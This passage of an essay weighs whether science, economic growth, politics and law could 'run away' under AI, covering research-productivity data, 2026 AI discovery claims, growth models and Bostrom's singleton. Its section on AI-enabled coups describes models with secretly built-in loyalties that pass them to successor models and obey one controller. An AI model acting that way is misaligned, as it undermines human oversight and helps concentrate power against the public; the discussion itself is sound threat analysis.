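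Donoho thinks a field needs shared data, shared code and a public leaderboard. Netflix's $1 million challenge had shared data and a leaderboard, but other researchers couldn't build on the entrants' code. Much clinical research lacks shared data because patient records are private. Where all three exist, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one part and post a better score for others to beat. Donoho argues that when results take almost no time to reproduce, a whole field can adopt a new method in almost no time too.

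His main example is Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells. At one meeting, the biologist he worked with wondered whether to trust it. A few meetings later, the message was that nobody would take their data seriously without it.

Donoho takes from Kurzweil the rule that a singularity arrives when the time between notable events drops to zero. Although this sounds like the literal sense of the word, he adds that a singularity in mathematics needn't blow up and that a noticeable break in behaviour is enough, so his singularity is a regime change. It is also partly a horizon, since he expects later progress to exceed what older experts can imagine. As evidence, he points to falling reproduction and adoption times. He would date the singularity to the full arrival of software that can take any published project, replace one algorithm with another throughout, rerun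 everything and report the new results.

The weakness of the argument is that the time spent reproducing earlier work can't fall below zero. If a research cycle takes 12 weeks and half of that goes on reproduction, eliminating that half doubles the pace once, but the other six weeks remain. Donoho seems to accept something like this, because he expects automatic recombination to bring only small gains and to use up the value of each human idea quickly. In one of his own examples, virologists had candidate vaccines against COVID-19 very soon after the virus's genetic sequence appeared online in January 2020, but regulation, manufacturing and public outreach took much longer. He also thinks Seurat spread mainly because it was easy to use and drew attractive plots, so quick adoption doesn't necessarily mean quick progress.

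### Measurements of growth and slowing

In the early 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that science could not keep growing as fast as it was. Pendlebury reports in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price found the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Price estimated that science had grown by five orders of magnitude in three centuries, and expected it to follow a logistic curve and level off. In a passage that Today in Science History reprints, he wrote that another two orders of magnitude would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. That hundredfold increase would take 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years at the rate he found for journals, which fits his 1963 warning that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away.

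The number of scientific publications hasn't levelled off. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases, one going back to the seventeenth century, and found that the cumulative number of publications grew by 4.1% a year on average, doubling every 17.3 years. When they fitted a single curve to all publications up to 2018, an exponential curve fitted better than a logistic one, which levels off. In the physical and technical sciences the logistic curve fitted slightly better, but curves with several periods of different growth fitted far better than either. Digital Scholarship describes a study by Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim that also found exponential growth, contrary to Price's prediction that growth would slow.

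This is weaker evidence against Price than it looks, because at 4.1% a year the total grew only about ninefold between 1963 and 2018, less than one of his two orders of magnitude. If growth followed a logistic curve with a ceiling at 100 times the 1963 level, the growth rate in 2018 would still have been about 91% of its original value. Price's limit was also a limit on people and money. AI researchers wouldn't count towards the population, so they could remove the limit on people but not the limit on money.

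Neither curve has a singularity, which matters more for whether discovery could run away. Hyperbolic growth would require the percentage growth rate to rise with the stock of knowledge. Bornmann and colleagues found that the rate changed between periods, but they link the changes to outside events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. Paper counts are also a poor measure of discovery.

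Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured output instead, which they split into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Their best-known case is Moore's law, which Thorstad also uses. Each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate productivity halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep chips improving at the same pace.

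If the 18-fold rise is spread evenly over the roughly 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, each doubling took about 15% more research than the last. With a fixed number of researchers, doubling times would have lengthened from 2 years to 2.3, then 2.6, and so on. In the notation of the first section, the exponent φ is about 0.8, which is too low for even exponential growth. The exponent would have been 1.8 if research capacity had risen in proportion to chip density, as it does with software quality in the AI loop. But the extra researchers mostly came from outside the loop, because companies hired them.

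Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is a strange baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that one more doubling takes more people than the first did. That is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't make a runaway more likely. A runaway requires percentage growth to rise, and the percentage growth in chip density stayed level only while effort kept rising. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in a wide range of case studies, and the blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that applied their method outside the United States.

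Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from −1 to 1 on how disruptive they were. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the older work it builds on, as if it had made that work obsolete. If 40 later papers cite only the paper in question, 20 cite both it and its references, and 40 cite only its references, its score is (40 − 20)/100 = 0.2. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field of science, though the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant.

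Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the index automatically gives a score of 1 to a paper with no recorded references, because the database can't show whether later papers cite its sources. Such gaps are more common in older records, and Holst and colleagues concluded that the gaps explain most of the decline. Petersen and colleagues (2024) showed that longer reference lists also push scores down, because an author who cites more papers is more likely to cite both a paper and its sources. Park and colleagues replied that the decline persists after they allow for missing references. Bloom's result is better evidence of slowing, because it doesn't depend on citation habits.

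### Mathematics, biology and AI research in 2026

All these series end before AI systems could do much research. In 2026, AI companies claimed discoveries in several fields, more in mathematics than in any other. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

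Verification is far from complete. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Some papers are also barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague would have put one of them "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

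Lean comes close to Donoho's frictionless reproducibility, since anyone can rerun the check. It can also be fast. Mint reports that the solution OpenAI claimed in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify. Without Lean, people have to check the proofs. If about 215 of the 372 families have no formal proof and each takes one mathematician a month to check, checking them all would take 18 years of work, compared with the roughly three hours the model spent on each result.

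Lean can't show that a result is new or that anyone needed it. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions already in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. There is also no evidence yet of a loop within mathematics, in which the new theorems make the next ones easier to prove. Proofs that experts can't read won't help people much, although a growing library of Lean proofs might help a model.

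Donoho's description of fast checking fits these events better than his explanation of AI progress. In 2023, he expected closed laboratories to have only a temporary advantage over the open research community, but the model behind the 722 manuscripts is closed.

In biology, the dispute is over whether the AI made a discovery at all. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500, which were then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of the enzymes.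 The company suspects a new gene-editing mechanism, but its researchers haven't determined what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts, and that Rodríguez Mestre worried this information had been used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that the company used his work.

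If Mestre's suspicion were correct, the 21 hours would partly reflect years of human research and would be a poor measure of Claude's speed. If it is wrong, AI has sped up the search but not the laboratory work that follows. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to find out what each candidate does and can study two at a time. Studying all 20 would take two and a half years, compared with about a day to produce the list.

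AI research should be a favourable case because it doesn't need a wet laboratory. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, time on graphics processors and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

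The agents did all the engineering, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the research was poor, and the two papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

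Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the choice of model probably wasn't the main problem, though newer models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that the gap could close if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then use their verdicts to train AI to do better research. The experiment couldn't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have judged both papers correctly.

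### Which sciences could accelerate together

How quickly researchers can check an answer seems to matter more than how difficult their field is. OpenAI's model may have settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while the agents in Kirgis's test failed at questions that ordinary research teams had answered in months. The mathematical problems were already stated, and a computer can check a formal proof, whereas the agents had to decide what evidence would settle their questions.

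The fields most likely to accelerate together are therefore mathematics with formal proofs, algorithm design, optimisation, software and the parts of machine learning with a clear score. These fields use the same AI models and chips, and progress in one can help another. For example, a faster optimisation method makes a model cheaper to train, and that model may then find better algorithms. This would be a joint process in the sense of the first section, though nobody has measured whether the links are strong enough to sustain it.

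Other fields would get only part of the benefit. Protein structure prediction has had open challenges since 1994, and AI transformed it, but the structures that test the predictions still come from laboratory experiments. Clinical medicine has private data and slow trials. Open-ended research, including some AI research, would also lag, even when it happens entirely on computers. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on such research and how much comes from improving well-defined scores. If much of it depends on open-ended research, the loop in AI is subject to some of the same delays as the rest of science.

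Donoho expects the gap between fields to widen, because funders and talented researchers will move to wherever progress is fastest. But the gap could also narrow. If AI makes hypotheses easy to produce, the experiments that test them become scarce by comparison, and a funder who wanted working drugs or materials would have reason to spend more on laboratories.

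## The economy: whether output could run away

A discovery changes how people live only after someone invests in it and puts it to use. Investment has its own feedback loop, in which output pays for machines that produce more output. People use the term "economic singularity" for two questions, one of which is whether this loop could run away.

### Explosive growth and the end of paid work

Economists usually use "singularity" to mean explosive growth of output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak, so a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. At 30% annual growth, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at the recent average of about 3%.

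Chace uses "economic singularity" to mean the end of paid work for most people. In 2015, he thought AI had hardly begun to destroy jobs but expected it to do so within three decades.

Chace's singularity and explosive growth could each happen without the other. For example, Chace's singularity would happen without explosive growth if machines learned to do nearly every job cheaply, but the supply of energy for production grew only 3% a year. Unless someone found a way to use energy more efficiently, output couldn't grow faster than 3% a year, but workers would still have to compete with very cheap machines.

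In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, AI does nine-tenths of all tasks and people move to the remaining tenth. On a middling assumption about how well some tasks can substitute for others, output rises 100-fold. Over ten years, that is growth of 58% a year, with everyone still employed. Wages would probably be high too, because human work would be the scarce input.

### What changes when capital can replace labour

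In ordinary growth theory, the feedback loop between output and investment weakens because the number of workers doesn't rise with the number of machines. In a common textbook version, eight times as many machines only double output. If people save a constant share of their income, investment also doubles, but the capital stock is eight times as large, so its percentage growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was.

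If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears. Eight times as many machines then produce eight times the output and pay for eight times the investment, so the growth rate holds steady. Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can increase it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that labour is unusual because it is a main source of output but cannot be accumulated in this way.

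An economy of this kind might grow quickly, but it wouldn't explode. If people save a quarter of output and each $3 of capital yields $1 of output a year, output grows only exponentially, at about 8% a year before wear and tear. An explosion requires something else to rise along with the capital.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two ways output could run away. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

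Type I requires machines to do every task in the production of goods while technology keeps improving at a steady rate g. If A is the level of technology and s is the share of output that people save, then, before wear and tear,

growth rate of output = g + sA

Suppose that g is 2% and sA starts at 8%. Output first grows by 10% a year. Technology doubles every 35 years, so growth reaches 18% after 35 years, 34% after 70 and 66% after 105.

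Type II can occur if machines take over research. In the simplest case, people still make the goods but capital, K, produces the ideas:

dA/dt = K × A^θ

The exponent θ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Capital comes from output, which rises with A, so the equation behaves much like dA/dt = A^(1+θ), which has a singularity if θ is above 0. The figures in the previous section imply a θ of about 0.8 for chip density, but Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply roughly −2.1 for the US economy as a whole, far below the threshold. Automated research alone would therefore not cause a Type II explosion across the economy if people still had to make the goods.

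Automating both goods and research makes the condition easier to meet. Let a be the share of tasks in goods production that machines do, and b the share in research. In a simple version of the model, a Type II explosion occurs if

b/(1 − a) > 1 − θ

At θ = 0, any two shares that add up to more than 100% are enough. At θ = −2.1, machines would have to do about 76% of the tasks in both. Jones has since noted that the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof, so the result stands. It depends on machines being able to compensate fairly well for slow human tasks. If they are worse at this than the formula assumes, people limit total output until machines can do every task.

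Output could also stay finite after an intelligence explosion. If production needs physical work that a superintelligence can't speed up, deliveries may still take a week even when thinking is almost free. Aghion and colleagues also describe an economic obstacle. Companies invest in an innovation expecting to profit before a better one replaces it. If each innovation still needs some human research and its replacement arrives almost at once, the investment becomes unprofitable and growth tapers off. Governments could fund the research instead, so this obstacle seems less firm than a physical limit.

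Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, place the two explosions at one end of a range of outcomes. In standard growth models, AI could also raise the growth rate permanently in a single step, or even lower it.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that the US economy was already heading for an explosion. In his model, the number of workers stays constant while "information capital", such as computers and software, becomes 10% more productive each year. If businesses can easily replace workers with this capital, its owners receive a growing share of income and growth accelerates. In his simulation, growth rises beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.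 This is a Type I explosion because growth is finite at every date.

Wages also rise in this simulation, by 200% a year in year 80, though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. People could live very well on their wages as long as they kept their jobs, which is an assumption of the model.

Easy substitution among the things people buy would not have the same effect. Even if consumers spent nearly everything on information goods, consumption would grow only as fast as that sector's productivity. Nordhaus treated such substitution as a second route to a singularity in his 2015 draft but dropped it from the revised version.

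The tests use US data up to about 2015.

| What an approaching singularity would involve | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses can easily replace labour with capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1) | An elasticity close to 1, too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
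| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed, weakly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Its share rose, though the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Passed, weakly |
| Industries that use information technology show unexplained productivity gains | No broad rise | Failed |

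The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss improvements in digital technology. If unmeasured improvements in computers were making other industries more productive, those industries' productivity should have seemed to rise for no visible reason.

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends. He counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, which his simulation reaches when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach a singularity.

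Later figures show no acceleration in output but a jump in spending on information capital. Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) describes US growth as stable at about 2% a year for 150 years. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that the five largest cloud companies spent roughly $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. It cites an estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027, or about 19% of US private fixed investment. This spending makes Nordhaus's straight-line projection for information capital look too slow, although the boom that companies are spending for may not come.

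The tests are good evidence that no gradual explosion was under way by 2015. They are weaker evidence against a later one, because past data on how easily machines replace workers come from machines that couldn't do most jobs. An AI that could do most jobs would change the quantity the first test measures.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if such an AI existed. Their main argument combines automated production with automated research. Doubling the number of workers, machines and buildings should roughly double output, since people could build a second copy of each factory. More output also pays for more research. From Bloom and colleagues' data, they take a return to research of 0.32 for the US economy, so doubling cumulative research improves technology by about 25%. Doubling both the inputs and cumulative research multiplies output by 2^1.32,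 or about 2.5. Output therefore grows by more than the inputs, which leads to hyperbolic growth.

A return of 0.32 would be far too low for runaway progress in software, where the threshold was 1. It is enough here because most of the growth comes from extra machines, and ideas only have to add to it. If land or another fixed input limited output so that doubling everything else raised it by less than about 60% (a factor of 2^0.68), growth would no longer be hyperbolic.

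Another of their arguments depends on the cost of an AI worker and requires no new technology. In 2023, they estimated that enough computing to match a human brain cost about $15,000. In their model, if people save 20% of output and divide it in the best proportions between AI workers and ordinary capital, the economy grows by about 30% a year. That figure leaves out wear and tear and the cost of robots. The $15,000 estimate could also be ten times too low, in which case the model gives only about 6% a year. At the rate hardware prices were then falling, a tenfold drop would take about eight years.

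They also consider a one-off jump like the 100-fold increase described above. It would count as explosive growth if it took less than about 17 years, even if growth then returned to normal.

They judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent an explosion. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the rules on nuclear power, because countries would gain too much from AI to hold back together. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to keep its industrial technology at home. This shows that bans can fail to stop technology from spreading abroad, but it is little evidence against regulation that could delay adoption within a country, as medical licensing does.

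Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. These limits would eventually end an explosion in output but wouldn't prevent one from starting. People might also insist on human teachers or therapists, just as they still pay to watch human chess players. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that such preferences apply to 5% to 10% of tasks, which they think leaves room for an enormous rise in output.

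Slow automation seems to be a more serious objection than they allow. They suppose that full automation might raise output 10,000-fold. Over 80 years, that would be growth of 12% a year, well short of an explosion, but they consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. Over 35 years, it would be almost exactly 30% a year, so their slowest case is on the borderline of explosive growth. They reply that growth would be uneven. The last tasks people perform would hold back all the rest, so automating them would produce a burst at the end.

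Even if each of nine obstacles had only a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of them did, assuming they were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu think they aren't independent, because an AI clever enough to get round one obstacle could probably get round others, which lowers that 61%. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work.

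### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy using many of these assumptions. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and part of the resulting output pays for more AI. During automation, simulated growth rises to between 2 and 20 times the usual 3%.

In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI to do 50% to 70%. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) tried to slow growth in the model by making three changes at once. They assumed that AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, that investors were unsure how far automation would go, and that displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive near full automation.

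The default run also gives world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. This forecast assumes an ideal level of AI investment, $25 trillion in 2025, which is about 66 times what the five largest cloud companies spent on all capital projects that year. Actual AI investment was far lower, so the 2027 forecast no longer follows even if the rest of the model is right.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is probably better evidence that the model leaves out something investors know. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model assumes enough computing power and innovation will eventually automate any task, and that AI can replace workers in every task without needing robots. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), a single planner makes all investment decisions for the benefit of a representative household, whereas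 real investors have rivals and worry about taxes and regulation.

Some of *GATE*'s omissions lower the growth it projects. It leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, and Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers find it too conservative because it does not include a runaway in software alone.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. Windfall Trust reports his estimate that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over a decade. He based it on the tasks that AI might affect, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu assume an AI that can do nearly all tasks. So they disagree largely about what AI will be able to do, and each side could be right about the kind of AI it has in mind. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *What AI means for growth and jobs*, disagree with forecasts of only moderate productivity gains, and stress that AI can automate the production of ideas as well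 as of goods and services.

### Adoption, profits and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Chace's singularity could begin without any of this growth, but employers would have to adopt AI widely first. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on responses to the same Census question reported in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If that pace continued, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. But this share is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, because a firm counts as a user whether AI runs its accounts or drafts an occasional email.

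Large companies have moved faster, with little visible effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need time to reorganise before they profit, or much of the extra work may have little value. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

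The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Both findings can be true because the affected group is small. If it made up 2% of the workforce and 19% of its members lost their jobs, overall unemployment would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points, which an ordinary change in the economy could hide.

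The gap could have opened without anyone losing a job, either because employers hired fewer beginners or because employment grew faster among their peers. If AI is the cause, older workers might be affected in the same way as AI improves. But experienced workers might also become more valuable if AI does the routine work and they check it. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel reject the view that AI's overall effect on employment must be negative. So far, the evidence points more to a change in who gets hired than to the disappearance of paid work.

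Even if most jobs disappeared, how people fared would depend on who owned the machines. Suppose output doubled and 80% of it went to the owners of capital. If everyone owned an equal share, each person would receive 1.6 times today's average income without working. If a few people owned everything, the rest would have to divide the remaining 20%, or live on whatever the owners or the state gave them. Chace expects even Americans to accept a universal basic income once most of them are unemployable, but he doubts it would be enough. He fears that a small minority would own most of the wealth, be the only people still economically active, and use new technology to make themselves mentally and physically different from everyone else.

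## Politics and culture: what could run away there

If a small minority came to own most of the machines, as Chace fears, politics would change along with the economy. But a runaway is harder to describe in politics. Economists can measure output, and in a model it can grow to infinity, but politics has no agreed quantity of that kind. A ruler's share of power, for example, can't exceed 100%. In culture, some counts could grow without limit, such as the number of songs on a streaming service, but few people would say that twice as many songs made twice as much culture.

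A singularity in politics or culture can therefore only be a horizon or a regime change, and both are common in ordinary history. The French Revolution surprised nearly everyone and replaced the old rules of politics without any runaway technology. Anyone who claims that politics or culture could run away should be able to name a self-reinforcing process and a sign that it had begun.

### One centre of power

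In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

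By Bostrom's definition, a singleton could form slowly, such as by treaty over several centuries, but few people would call that a singularity. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, citing a historical trend towards higher levels of organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The breakup of empires complicates this trend and largely explains why the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. The UN adds a layer above the nation state, but it can't tax citizens or overrule a nuclear power, so it lacks the powers that Bostrom's definition requires.

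He also describes a faster route, in which a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology gives one agency a decisive lead, which it uses to stop others from catching up. Runaway growth would widen such a lead, as the growth equations from the first section show. Suppose a leader starts with 10% more technology than its only rival, and neither can copy the other. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10% ahead, but if both grow hyperbolically, by dx/dt = x², its percentage lead increases.

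| Time | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

Real rivals copy each other, which would shrink the gap. A leader also has to be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

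*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how power could concentrate within a single country. People who seize power have always needed other people's help. When hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, the coup collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed whoever controlled them, this check would disappear. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, loyalties secretly built into a model, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

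The feedback loop here is the one in AI research, which could widen the lead of whichever group has the best AI. A model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to the models it helps to develop. One early sign would be a growing gap between what a company's internal models can do and what anyone outside can use or inspect. No coup of this kind has taken place, so the case rests on reasoning about what future AI could do. Even a successful coup would give only one country a single ruler, and it would lead to a singleton only if that ruler then subdued every other state.

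Bostrom suggests that a singleton, once formed, might last forever, because surveillance and mind control could prevent any challenge from inside. Its formation would then be a more complete regime change than any revolution so far. But he also says that wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control.

### The end of central government

The futurist Max Borders expects networks and encryption to break up the world's centres of power. He calls the turning point "the social singularity", a term Jedlička uses for something quite different. In *The End Of Politics AudioChapter from The Social Singularity AudioBook*, a recording from his 2018 book, Borders (2024) describes his version as a point beyond which people will have reorganised themselves and will act "more like a hive mind". According to *Should we look forward to the Social Singularity?*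 (2018), a blog post about the book, mass adoption of secure networking technologies would bring this about and make some existing institutions obsolete.

Borders takes the mechanism from Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems. A group that outgrows the equality of a small clan puts one person in charge. As it grows further, it adds layers of managers, and each layer simplifies what the layer above has to understand. Such a hierarchy can grow very large without breaking. If each manager directs ten people, seven layers below the top are enough for ten million. But once the group's collective behaviour becomes too complex for one person to grasp, the hierarchy either fails or turns into something more like a network, in which people deal directly with one another. In Borders's loop, this spreading of decisions hastens the transition.

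In the Free Thoughts podcast episode *Can We Evolve Beyond Government*, Borders adds a second mechanism, using Uber as an example. The economist Mancur Olson observed that a small group can often keep a rule that benefits it and harms everyone else, because each outsider loses too little to fight back. Taxi owners protected their licences this way. When Uber began operating in a legal grey area, many passengers gained a reason to defend it, and the old rules became harder to enforce. Borders hopes technology will let people leave governments as easily as they left taxis, so they can try many systems and keep whatever works.

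Uber is a poor example of decentralisation, because one company can change fares or remove drivers in many cities at once. Passengers moved from many local cartels to a few large firms. Borders's better examples are businesses such as Morning Star, a tomato processor that works without a conventional management hierarchy. But these businesses still rely on a state to enforce their contracts, and he concedes in the interview that hierarchy sometimes works better, for instance in a small company with a talented founder. Governments have also grown. Those of today's rich countries typically spent around a tenth of national output before the First World War, and they now spend roughly 40%. A sustained fall in that share, together with people moving to private courts or currencies, would suggest that Borders was right.

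His argument also has a gap concerning AI. In the interview, he says that a hierarchy's limit depends on how much information any one node can process. So far, the top node has been a person with advisers. A ruler with a superintelligent adviser could process far more, which by Borders's own account would raise the limit. AI might then let a central government manage a society too complex for any human ruler, so it could prolong hierarchy as easily as end it.

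### Law without uncertainty

Law is the only part of politics for which scholars have developed a separate idea of a singularity in some detail. Alarie (2016), in *The Path of the Law*, proposed the "legal singularity" and used tax law to explain it. Much law consists of standards, which courts apply after the event. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, whereas "drive at no more than 50 km/h" is a rule that drivers can know beforehand. Alarie expects law to move from standards to complex systems of rules that people can query in advance, and then to ever more complete rules. For speed limits, that might mean a separate limit for every road, vehicle and type of weather. In the end, all areas of law would be completely specified and stay more or less in equilibrium.

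The legal singularity is a regime change that ends close to equilibrium, the opposite of runaway growth. Its feedback loop is also weak. Past judgments give software the data to predict future ones, and better predictions make it easier to write precise rules. But when both sides can predict the result, they have less reason to go to court, so there are fewer new judgments to learn from.

Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie developed the idea in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. They argue that legal uncertainty favours rich and powerful people, who can afford to exploit it, and that almost any legal question could one day have an instant and just answer. Their main evidence is that their models predict rulings on one doctrine in US tax law with more than 90% accuracy. The models' errors would probably cluster in unusual cases, where people most need an answer.

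Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, thinks this accuracy covers only half of what courts do. Courts correct errors by comparing a case with earlier ones, which machine learning can imitate. They also stretch old concepts to fit new facts, and sometimes break with precedent when they do. Markou cites Reuben Binns's related point that a single new judgment can overrule all the earlier ones, but to a model trained on 10,000 cases it is just one more data point. This objection applies better to the statistical models of ten years ago than to current language models, which can apply a new judgment as soon as they are given it. It is harder to say whether they would also break with precedent when they should.

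Other critics accept that the legal singularity might be possible but think it would do harm. In *Will the 'Legal Singularity' Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (2020), Weber grants that it would make the legal system more efficient in a narrow sense, but argues that it would undermine the rule of law. Markou explains that Weber values predictable law because it restrains governments, and universal law because it expresses people's membership of one political community. Aidid and Alarie reply that most people can't work out what today's law is, and that the law already treats people differently, for instance when courts decide how much care someone should have taken.

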